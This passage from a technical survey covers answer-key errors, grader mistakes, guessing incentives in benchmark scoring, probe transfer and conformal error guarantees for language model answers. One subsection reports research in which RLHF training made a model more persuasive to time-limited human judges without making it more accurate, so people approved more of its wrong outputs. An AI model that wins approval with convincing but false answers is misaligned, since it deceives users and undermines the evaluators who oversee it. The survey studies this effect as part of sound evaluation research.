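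accuracy = (a + s₀ − 1) / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)

Here, a is the share of all answers the judge accepts, s₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts, and s₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of the released answers, including every correct one, but rejects only half of the wrong ones. The true accuracy is then 0.45/0.50, or 90 per cent, so the error rate is 10 per cent, twice the 5 per cent implied by the judge's labels.

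Measuring s₀ is hard because few of the answers a good system releases are wrong. If 10 per cent are wrong, people must label about 500 released answers to find 50 wrong ones. If the judge catches 25 of the 50, the 95 per cent interval for s₀ runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 86 to 92 per cent, even if the other two numbers are known exactly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the judge on more answers cannot remove this uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as the denominator shrinks, which happens when a judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Such a judge can still look accurate if most answers are correct.

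According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers can reuse human labels for a new model if the judge's error rates stay the same. This is a strong assumption. For example, the GPT-3.5 judge that Wang and colleagues tested was much less accurate on Bing Chat's long answers than on FiD's short ones. Error rates may also differ between released answers and answers in general, so a human-labeled sample drawn from all answers could give the wrong correction for the released ones.

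*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to use a known noise level to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given for prediction sets. The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true label. A grader that is more likely to pass wrong answers if they are fluent violates that assumption.

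## Wrong answer keys and mistaken human approval

Mistakes in an answer key produce wrong labels when a person or a program compares answers with it. Researchers have audited several keys by looking up the answers again or by asking other people the same questions. They report problem rates from about 3 per cent for one set of short factual questions to more than a quarter for some expert-level questions.

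### What a wrong key does

When the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for giving the true answer, such as "Edison" in the Hall of Fame example, and a model that has learned the common error gains one.

Such mistakes matter much more for a strong model than for a weak one. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and a model gives false answers to 2 per cent of questions, spread evenly. It fails about 19 of the 970 questions with correct keys. It also gives true answers to about 29 of the other 30, which are all marked as failures. Of the roughly 49 recorded failures, about 60 per cent are true answers.

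The table extends this to other error rates, assuming no false answer matches a wrong key. The last column applies the formula for random labelling errors to a confidence signal with a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Model's true error rate | Recorded failures | True answers among them | Share | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 321 | 21 | 7% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 127 | 27 | 21% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 49 | 29 | 60% | 0.62 |
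| 1% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.58 |

Wrong answer keys, like grader errors, make the same signal look worse on a better model. They also make error guarantees stricter than intended. If 3 per cent of the keys for high-scoring answers are wrong, a system with a 5 per cent error target can let through only about 2 per cent of truly false answers.

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) looked for this effect in the failures of one strong system, which answered 470 questions about a user's past conversations and failed 25 of them in at least one of two runs. The audit attributed about eight of these failures to the answer key, but called seven of the eight borderline. The other was a question about the cost of workshops. The auditors first listed its key, $720, as clearly wrong because they thought the conversations didn't mention a $500 fee. When they rechecked, they found that the user had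 mentioned the fee and the key was right, so audits of answer keys also need to be checked.

### Audits of the older datasets

For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one researcher checked the answer keys for 100 TriviaQA questions by looking up the answers online. Fifty of the questions came from a group that at least one saved version of a model had answered correctly, and all 50 keys were right. The other 50 were 25 questions scored correct and 25 scored incorrect. Three of the keys for the questions scored incorrect were wrong.

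Three of the 25 recorded failures (12 per cent) were therefore labelled using a wrong answer key, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Wrong keys are probably rarer than 3 in 50 across TriviaQA as a whole, because the researcher deliberately included more failures than a good model would produce. Another five of the 100 keys were correct but incomplete, so grading against them would reject other acceptable answers.

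Wang and colleagues dropped 16 per cent of their Natural Questions sample and 3 per cent of their TriviaQA sample during screening. These figures include both outdated questions and bad answer keys, but leave out ordinary factual errors.

Similar faults turn up in datasets whose answers come from a database of facts. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives examples from WebQSP, where the key to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, and the key to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. In another dataset, FreeBaseQA, 98.7 per cent of the keys were correct, but many of the questions were very simple.

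*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) had already proposed having people settle such cases. It argued that official evaluations should not simply accept annotation errors, since anyone who read the passage closely would notice them. One of its examples is the question "Which French kind issued this declaration?", where "kind" is a typo for "king".

Questions with many right answers need a different kind of check. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) pooled the answers in the original key with those from every system tested. People then labeled each answer as a match, debatable or no match. The researchers excluded debatable answers from the scoring, so giving or omitting one did not affect a system's result.

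### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 as a harder test of short factual answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answer key was built. One AI trainer, a person paid to write and check data for language models, wrote a question with its answer and a source. The question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change, and at least one of four OpenAI models had to get it wrong. A second trainer then answered it without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions.

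A third trainer answered 1,000 of these, and 56 of the answers did not match the key. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected 15, and the third trainer had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 exposed real problems, giving an estimated error rate of about 3 per cent. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed or there were two right answers.

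The true error rate may be higher, because the check cannot detect an error that all three trainers took from the same page. Wikipedia is a source for about four in five of the questions.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, mostly for reasons other than errors. For example, the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and many others relied on websites that restrict use by AI developers. When 1,218 questions were left, the researchers checked them for conflicting sources, using the original references and several models with web search, and removed 145 (12 per cent).

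That is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures describe different sets of questions. In earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Good models tend to be marked wrong on questions with bad keys, so selecting for difficulty this way also selects for bad keys.

They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The accepted answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 changed from 8,282 to any number between 8,199 and 8,365, so 8,333 now counts as correct. Small counts must still be exact, while the largest quantities get a margin of about 5 per cent. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, about as much as removing 101 non-numeric questions with conflicting sources did.

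### How newer benchmarks score "I don't know"

SimpleQA's LLM judge grades "I don't know" as not attempted instead of incorrect. If a model answers a share c of all questions correctly and attempts a share a, its accuracy on the questions it attempts is c/a. The headline F-score is the harmonic mean of c and c/a, which simplifies to:

F = 2c / (1 + a)

This formula encourages guessing. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model that scores 40 per cent gains from any guess with a better than 20 per cent chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and describe an alternative in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses p points and "I don't know" scores 0. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above p/(p + 1), which is 90 per cent when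 p is 9.

In 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 36 per cent of the questions and got 54 per cent of those right, while GPT-4.1 attempted 99 per cent and got 40 per cent of those right. GPT-4.1 had a much higher F-score, 40 against 28, even though it was wrong more often when it answered. Haas and colleagues kept the F-score but closed another loophole by counting as not attempted any response that lists several candidates without choosing one.

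Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a different approach for AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 knowledge questions. Accuracy and avoiding false answers count as separate components, and accuracy has twice the weight. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, ranks models by their accuracy on all questions, so "I don't know" earns no more than a false answer. But it also asks models for their confidence and reports a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

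### Humanity's Last Exam and its corrections

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human review only if several leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met this condition. The reviewers all had a graduate degree in their field, but their instructions, given in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), did not require them to solve a question that would take more than five minutes.

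In Humanity's Last Exam, as in SimpleQA Verified, a wrong key helps a question pass the difficulty filter, and a reviewer who does not work out the answer may then miss the mistake. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for science, checked the exam's 321 text-only questions on chemistry and biology, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18 per cent.

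Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. Experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and compared the answer with eight attempts by each of several models. They approved 668 items unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed repairs for faulty items, and a final group of experts decided on the corrected versions of 1,143 items. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, often because nobody available had the expertise to judge them. In one question, about which part of the brain was responsible for a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye, the answer was corrected from the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, to the midbrain.

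The repairs covered 1,143 items, 46 per cent of the exam, but some of these had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The models' results give a better estimate of how many had a changed question or answer. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the text questions overall and 38 points on those with such a change. If its scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26 per cent of the text questions. Results from four other models give the same share. This share includes unclear questions and formatting errors, so the share with wrong keys is smaller.

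The repairs also changed how well calibrated the models appeared. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence there had come from faults in the exam. However, models helped to find the faults and propose the repairs, which may have pulled the new keys towards answers that models tend to give and so produced some of the improvement. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

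Faulty questions and wrong keys can distort the evaluation of confidence signals in opposite directions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired the wording of a faulty question, the models' average stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. An ambiguous question may therefore get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, which makes the signal seem better at predicting correctness than it is. If a question is clear and only the key is wrong, a well-informed model is confident in a correct answer that gets marked wrong, so the signal seems worse than it is.

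The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, which it updates with outside feedback. The September 2026 version replaced some easy questions with harder ones. The newest form is HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 per cent, scoring 78 on reasoning and 58 on knowledge. The announcement describes the set as "refined" but does not explain how the answer keys were checked, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures are wrong answers and how many are due to faulty keys.

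Specialist authors and reviewers do not prevent such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take a researcher days. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of them in a June update, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Strong models are now useful for finding errors in benchmarks.

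### When people approve false answers

Every wrong key in HLE is also a false answer that people approved. The reviewers were qualified, but they had little time and saw an answer that the question's author believed.

Training can make false answers more persuasive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, rewards a model for responses that people prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's output before and after the model had this training. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with reliable labels. The tasks were questions about long texts (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS).

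The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people approved (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 per cent on QuALITY and 18.3 per cent on APPS. Nobody had trained the model to deceive. The reward came from data on which responses people prefer, and a convincing wrong answer could apparently earn it just as a right one could.

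These models are old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. The time limit also matters, since a person with an hour could read the whole text or run the program, but most labelling projects have time limits too. The result is a particular problem for alignment predictors trained on quick human verdicts, because they would learn to give high scores to whatever persuades people.

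People judge answers better when they have to find the answer themselves. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), 34 annotators answered 1,549 questions about videos in their own words, citing the part of the video that supported each answer, before seeing the key. They judged 19 questions unanswerable and changed the key on 313 of the other 1,530 (20 per cent). In 94 cases (6 per cent of the 1,530), they chose a different original option, which suggests the key was plainly wrong. In the other 219, they rewrote the option's text, and some of those changes may be small.

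People working independently also make mistakes. The third trainer's 13 errors in the SimpleQA check amount to 1.3 per cent of the questions. Seven were incomplete answers, such as a year where the question asked for the month as well, and the other six contradicted the source the trainer had cited. This error rate is harmless when testing a model that is wrong a third of the time, but not when testing one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

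### Where human labels are the right standard

Human labels are easiest to justify when the doubt is about meaning. People can see that "Kit Kat Klub" and "KitKat" refer to the same club, that "1840s" is precise enough for some questions but not others, or that a question has no good answer. They can also judge whether a reply is useful to the person who asked, which answer keys don't record. If the aim is to predict what people will accept, their verdict is the right label by definition, even when they accept something false.

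If the aim is to measure truth, a labeller's verdict is only as reliable as their access to the facts. A labeller can settle most trivia questions in a few minutes with a search engine. But if the question concerns a recent discovery in chemistry, a long story or a complicated program, quick approval by a non-specialist is weak evidence that the answer is correct, and approval by a specialist who has not worked through the problem is not much better. Independent answers from several experts are more reliable, and for code or formal mathematics a program can often check the result directly.

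Checking a key takes less work as models improve. In the example with a 2 per cent error rate, a person could find nearly all the wrong keys by reviewing the 49 recorded failures instead of looking up all 1,000 answers. This review misses any question where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Researchers also have to apply the corrections to every model they compare, because fixing only the questions that one model failed would favour that model.

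## Tests on new questions, newer models and longer answers

Even with accurate labels, a test only shows how well a predictor works on the kind of question in that test. People ask language models many other kinds of question and often want longer answers. Researchers check how much this matters by training a predictor or setting a threshold on one dataset and testing it on another.

### An early test on mixed questions

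In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model, to find answers in the Wikipedia passages of SQuAD. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The model got 81 per cent of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18 to 48 per cent of those from the other datasets.

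The simplest measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. When this was 0.6, about 80 per cent of the SQuAD answers were right, compared with 45 per cent of the answers to unfamiliar questions. With a single threshold, the system therefore released too many answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep 80 per cent of its released answers correct, it could answer only 48 per cent of the mixed questions. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 75 per cent.

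A trained predictor raised the 48 per cent to 54 when all its training examples came from SQuAD, and to 56 when half came from a second dataset that was not the one used in the test. The examples from the second dataset helped most when it was similar to the test dataset. For example, TriviaQA and SearchQA both use passages from web pages, and training on examples from either one helped on the other.

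Some of the apparent failures were labelling errors. Kamath and colleagues read 100 high-confidence TriviaQA answers that had been labelled wrong. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or marked a slightly different stretch of text from the one in the answer key.

### Moving a threshold between datasets

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 confidence signals on newer models. They set thresholds using 500 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions or GSM8K (school maths problems), then applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Each threshold had a target, such as catching 80 per cent of the wrong answers. The table shows, for Llama-3-8B, the gap in percentage points between the target and the share of wrong answers caught, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100 per cent.

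| Signal | Threshold from TriviaQA | Threshold from Natural Questions | Threshold from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Length-normalised probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Verbalised confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| Trained probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

The first four signals need no training on labelled answers, so moving the threshold does not change how they rank the TriviaQA answers. Their AUROC is therefore the same in all three columns, and the threshold causes the whole increase in error. Only four of the 19 signals, including semantic entropy, stayed within 10 points of the target in every test.

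Adding typing errors or earlier conversation to the prompts did little harm to most signals, but telling the model to answer confidently and without hesitation made many of them worse. Signals based on agreement among samples declined less than others.

### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Because probes learn from labelled answers, a change of dataset can spoil their ranking as well as the threshold. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to measure this in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). They scored each probe with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system withholds those it is least confident in. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0, and a worse-than-random one below 0.

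The table gives average scores for a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The short answers are from TriviaQA, CoQA and the science dataset SciQ. The long ones are news summaries and answers to questions about medical research. AlignScore, the fact-consistency model described earlier, supplied the training labels, and either AlignScore or an LLM judge graded the test answers.

| Training data | Short answers, AlignScore | Short answers, LLM judge | Long answers, AlignScore | Long answers, LLM judge |
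|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The probe was much less useful on every unfamiliar dataset. Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on the short answers when correctness was measured by AlignScore, so the probe beat it only on familiar questions. Variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity to the test, because training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on one from the same task.

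Ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses. A probe on the model's last layer scored 0.54 on familiar short answers, not far below the middle-layer probe, but −0.12 after training on one other dataset from the same task.

Probes lose less performance when the new questions are similar to the ones they were trained on. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that predict an error before the model, Gemma-3-4B, starts to answer. Moving from a probe's own dataset to others of the same type lowered the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56 across nine medical datasets and from 0.76 to 0.71 across five reading-comprehension datasets. When probes trained on one type were tested on the other, the average was about 0.50, no better than guessing. However, the labels also differed between the two types, since an LLM judge graded the medical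 answers and a word-overlap rule graded the reading-comprehension answers.

Training on all the other medical datasets at once raised the average to 0.63, about the same as training on the test dataset itself. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in the model's internal state raised it further, to as much as 0.69. But 250 numbers chosen at random gave 0.68, so most of the gain came from making the probe smaller rather than from choosing the right numbers.

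The source of the questions can affect a probe's performance more than their subject does. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), moving a probe from one medical exam dataset to another lowered its AUROC two to four times as much as changing the medical specialty or style of language did.

A probe can fail on a new dataset even when the model's internal state contains information about correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, another dataset of true and false answers. This is worse than guessing, so the probes tended to give wrong answers the higher scores. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a different pattern from the one learned on TruthfulQA.

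The obvious remedy is therefore to retrain on the new questions, which doesn't have to take many labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that probes trained on about 128 to 256 labelled answers did well on familiar datasets, and that more labels improved them only modestly.

Some trained components transfer, such as the model that Hoche and colleagues trained to compare answers. The subject matters less for judging whether two answers give the same fact than for judging whether an answer is true.

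### How a guarantee fails on new questions

The guarantee on the false discovery rate assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which fails if the calibration questions are trivia and the new ones are medical. Wrong answers may be more common, or get higher scores, on the medical questions than in the calibration set.

Suppose a system has 1,000 labelled trivia answers for calibration and a target of 5 per cent. The model gets 80 per cent of trivia questions right, and the threshold passes 60 per cent of the correct answers and 12 per cent of the wrong ones. The table compares a batch of 1,000 trivia questions with two batches of 1,000 medical questions. The model gets half the questions wrong in each medical batch. In the second, it is also more confident in its wrong answers, and 30 per cent of them pass.

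| | Trivia | Medical, same scores | Medical, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers above the threshold | 480 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 24 | 60 | 150 |
| Error rate estimated by Conformal Alignment | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| True error rate | 4.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Conformal Alignment would partly adjust to the change. Fewer medical answers pass, so the estimated error rate rises above 5 per cent and the method sets a stricter threshold. But the estimate is still calculated as if wrong answers were as common as in trivia. In the first medical batch they are 2.5 times as common, so an estimate of 5 per cent would mean a true rate of about 12 per cent. The confident errors are worse because they raise the true rate while bringing the estimate closer to the target.

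A method can allow for a change in how often answers are wrong. According to *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026), arguments based on ranks require only that the scores of wrong answers have the same distribution in the calibration set and the new set. A p-value that compares a new answer only with the wrong calibration answers therefore remains valid if wrong answers become more common. The method loses power, however, because it can no longer use the low error rate in the calibration set to relax its threshold. It also doesn't help if the wrong answers become more confident.

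Error rates can far exceed the chosen limit when thresholds are applied to a new set of questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds on TriviaQA for an error limit of 10 per cent and used them on NQ-Open. With four open models, between 39 and 56 per cent of the released answers were wrong. The labels came from exact match, so people would probably have accepted some of the answers counted as wrong, but calibration used the same strict rule.

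When Badshah and colleagues calibrated their system for comparing responses on an easy benchmark and used it on harder ones, the error rate reached 20 per cent, twice the 10 per cent limit they had set. When they calibrated it on harder benchmarks and used it on an easy one, the error rate was 3.5 to 6.7 per cent, but the system withheld judgement more often than necessary. Between two benchmarks of similar difficulty, the error rate stayed within the limit.

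Even a change of subject within one benchmark can make a method less reliable. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tested sets of candidate answers that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time, calibrating on one MMLU subject and testing on another. For several models, the sets fell short of 90 per cent in more than half of the subject pairs. Chance alone would put nearly half of the pairs slightly below 90 per cent, so the pairs that fell far below it are stronger evidence of a problem.

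Updating the threshold as feedback arrives may not help. Kotte tried a standard method of this kind on 16 transfers between datasets. It exceeded the 10 per cent limit at every setting in 14 of them and released almost no answers in the other two. Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it releases some answers and learns the correct labels only for those. A reliable monitor therefore needs labels for withheld answers too.

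### Groups hidden by an average

A system can meet its target overall and still fail on one subject, as Huang and colleagues found on MMLU. Suppose 90 per cent of the released answers are about trivia and have an error rate of 2 per cent, while the other 10 per cent are medical and have an error rate of 32 per cent. The overall rate is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

The system meets a 5 per cent target, but almost a third of the medical answers it releases are wrong. This can happen even when the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, because both sets can contain the same mix of subjects. If medical answers later make up 30 per cent of those released, the overall error rate rises to 11 per cent, although the system is no worse on either subject.

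Huang and colleagues' remedy was to calibrate each subject separately. This works only if the system can identify a question's subject, and it can't correct miscalibration in a group that nobody thought to define, such as questions about rare diseases within medicine.

### When the model is better than the target

LLaMA-2 got up to a quarter of the TriviaQA questions wrong in the Conformal Alignment experiments. Newer models did better in *I-CALM* (2026), where 14.5 per cent of GPT-5 mini's TriviaQA answers and 7.8 per cent of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's were wrong. Both are small versions of their developers' models, so the strongest models probably make even fewer errors.

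A system using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite could release every answer and still meet a 10 per cent FDR target. Its FDR would be 7.8 per cent and its power 100 per cent, even if random numbers replaced the predictor's scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) reports this pattern on TriviaQA, as Gui and colleagues did for loose targets. Such results show that the model is accurate but provide almost no information about the predictor.

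A target below the model's error rate is more informative. Kotte gives the smallest share of answers that any system must then withhold. If a model's error rate is μ and the target is α, the share is at least:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

The best possible system withholds only wrong answers until the error rate among the rest meets the target. With a 5 per cent target, it would withhold 2.9 per cent of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's answers. A system with a useless signal would have to withhold nearly everything, so the share of answers a system releases shows how good its signal is. On TriviaQA, 27 per cent of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's answers were wrong by exact match. Even a system with perfect scores would have to withhold 19 per cent of them to meet a 10 per cent target.

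Models make more errors on harder questions, but a signal that predicts errors on easy questions may not work on hard ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares three signals based on the probabilities of the answer's first token. Their AUROCs were 0.77 to 0.89 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, a general set, but 0.45 to 0.47 on MedXpertQA, a harder medical set. Five methods of correcting the scores raised the AUROC on MedXpertQA by at most 0.001. Correction can adjust scores that are too high overall, but it can't make a signal separate correct answers from wrong ones if the signal doesn't already do so.

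High accuracy may also come from questions the model saw in training. TriviaQA's questions and answers came from public quiz websites, and the dataset has been public since 2017. A model that has memorised a question will tend to repeat the right answer in every sample, which makes agreement between samples look like a better signal of correctness than it would be on new questions. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily measure the effect. Transfer tests don't rule it out, because a dataset that is new to the predictor may be familiar to the language model.

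Jafar and colleagues found 29 pairs of nearly identical questions across two of their medical datasets, including some with one question in a training set and the other in a test set. Removing both datasets from training at once made little difference to the results, so the overlap probably did not affect their conclusions.

### Long answers

A single label works for a short answer such as "Kit Kat Klub" but not for a biography. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of being free of errors. An answer with one false date gets the same strict yes-or-no label as one that is entirely invented.

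The graders' labels also agree less on long answers. When Stacey and colleagues trained a probe on an LLM judge's labels and tested it against AlignScore's labels, it scored 0.66 on short answers from familiar datasets but −0.08 on long ones. The two sets of labels evidently reflected different qualities. Sequence probability, the strongest simple signal for short answers, scored about zero on long ones.

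Researchers often split a long answer into claims and judge each separately. Bakman and colleagues compared three ways of computing a confidence signal for a claim. The first treats the claim as an answer to the original question. The second has a model write a new question that the claim answers. The third also has the model answer the new question, and gives the claim low confidence if that answer doesn't match it. The third worked best and the first worst, and averaging over several new questions helped further. Even so, the signals ranked claims in long answers less well than they ranked short trivia answers.

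Probes trained on short questions can be a starting point for checking longer answers. Srey and colleagues applied them to the claims in texts about 500 subjects, including people, places and films. Some did about as well as probes trained on a limited number of labelled claims from such texts, though results varied between settings.

Error guarantees can also apply to the individual claims in an answer. One approach removes the least certain claims until the rest meet a target for factual accuracy. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this approach with calibration claims that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. With this calibration, accuracy on other models' claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. Splitting an answer into claims makes the labels more precise, but the claims used for calibration must still resemble the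 new ones.

In an answer with several steps, an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies only the opening part of a solution and limits the chance that this part contains an error. When the researchers calibrated the method on arithmetic and applied it to GSM8K word problems, the error rate was 14.8 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent.

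### Lists and structured outputs

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) collects 9,045 questions whose reference answers are lists of three to ten items. One asks which Bruno Mars songs received nominations for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer, and its reference answer has three songs. If a model names two of them and adds one that doesn't qualify, its answer is partly right, so neither "correct" nor "wrong" describes it well.

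ListQA's grader first uses word overlap to find the best pairing of items in the model's list with items in the reference list. An LLM judge then marks each pair. Two of the three songs the model named are right, and they cover two of the three songs in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compare items separately because a judge given the whole list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible.

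None of the 34 models tested reached an F1 of 37 per cent without extended reasoning before the answer. Giving a model the Wikipedia page that contained the answer raised its score substantially, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts, not arranging them. A model that answers trivia questions about single facts well may still be unable to produce a complete list.

Conformal risk control can handle partial credit by replacing the yes-or-no label with a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the F1 score. It then searches for a threshold that keeps the average loss of the released outputs below a limit. Kotte tested when such a threshold could be found, using 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence signal and limit. The tasks were answering and classifying questions, extracting names from text and producing JSON, a structured data format. The limits ranged from 5 to 20 per cent,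 and each had to be met with 90 per cent confidence.

The most powerful of three statistical bounds certified a threshold in 80 of the 716 combinations (11 per cent). At a limit of 10 per cent, almost all the certified cases were JSON tasks, where the models' average loss was only 3 per cent and the system could often release everything. The certificates were reliable when the new data resembled the calibration data, as only one of 409 certified thresholds over five random splits exceeded its limit in testing.

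With the error limit raised to 40 per cent, Kotte could certify 13 per cent of the question-answering cases and 28 per cent of the name-extraction cases. A system that is wrong up to 40 per cent of the time might help a person sort documents for review, but few people would rely on its answers.
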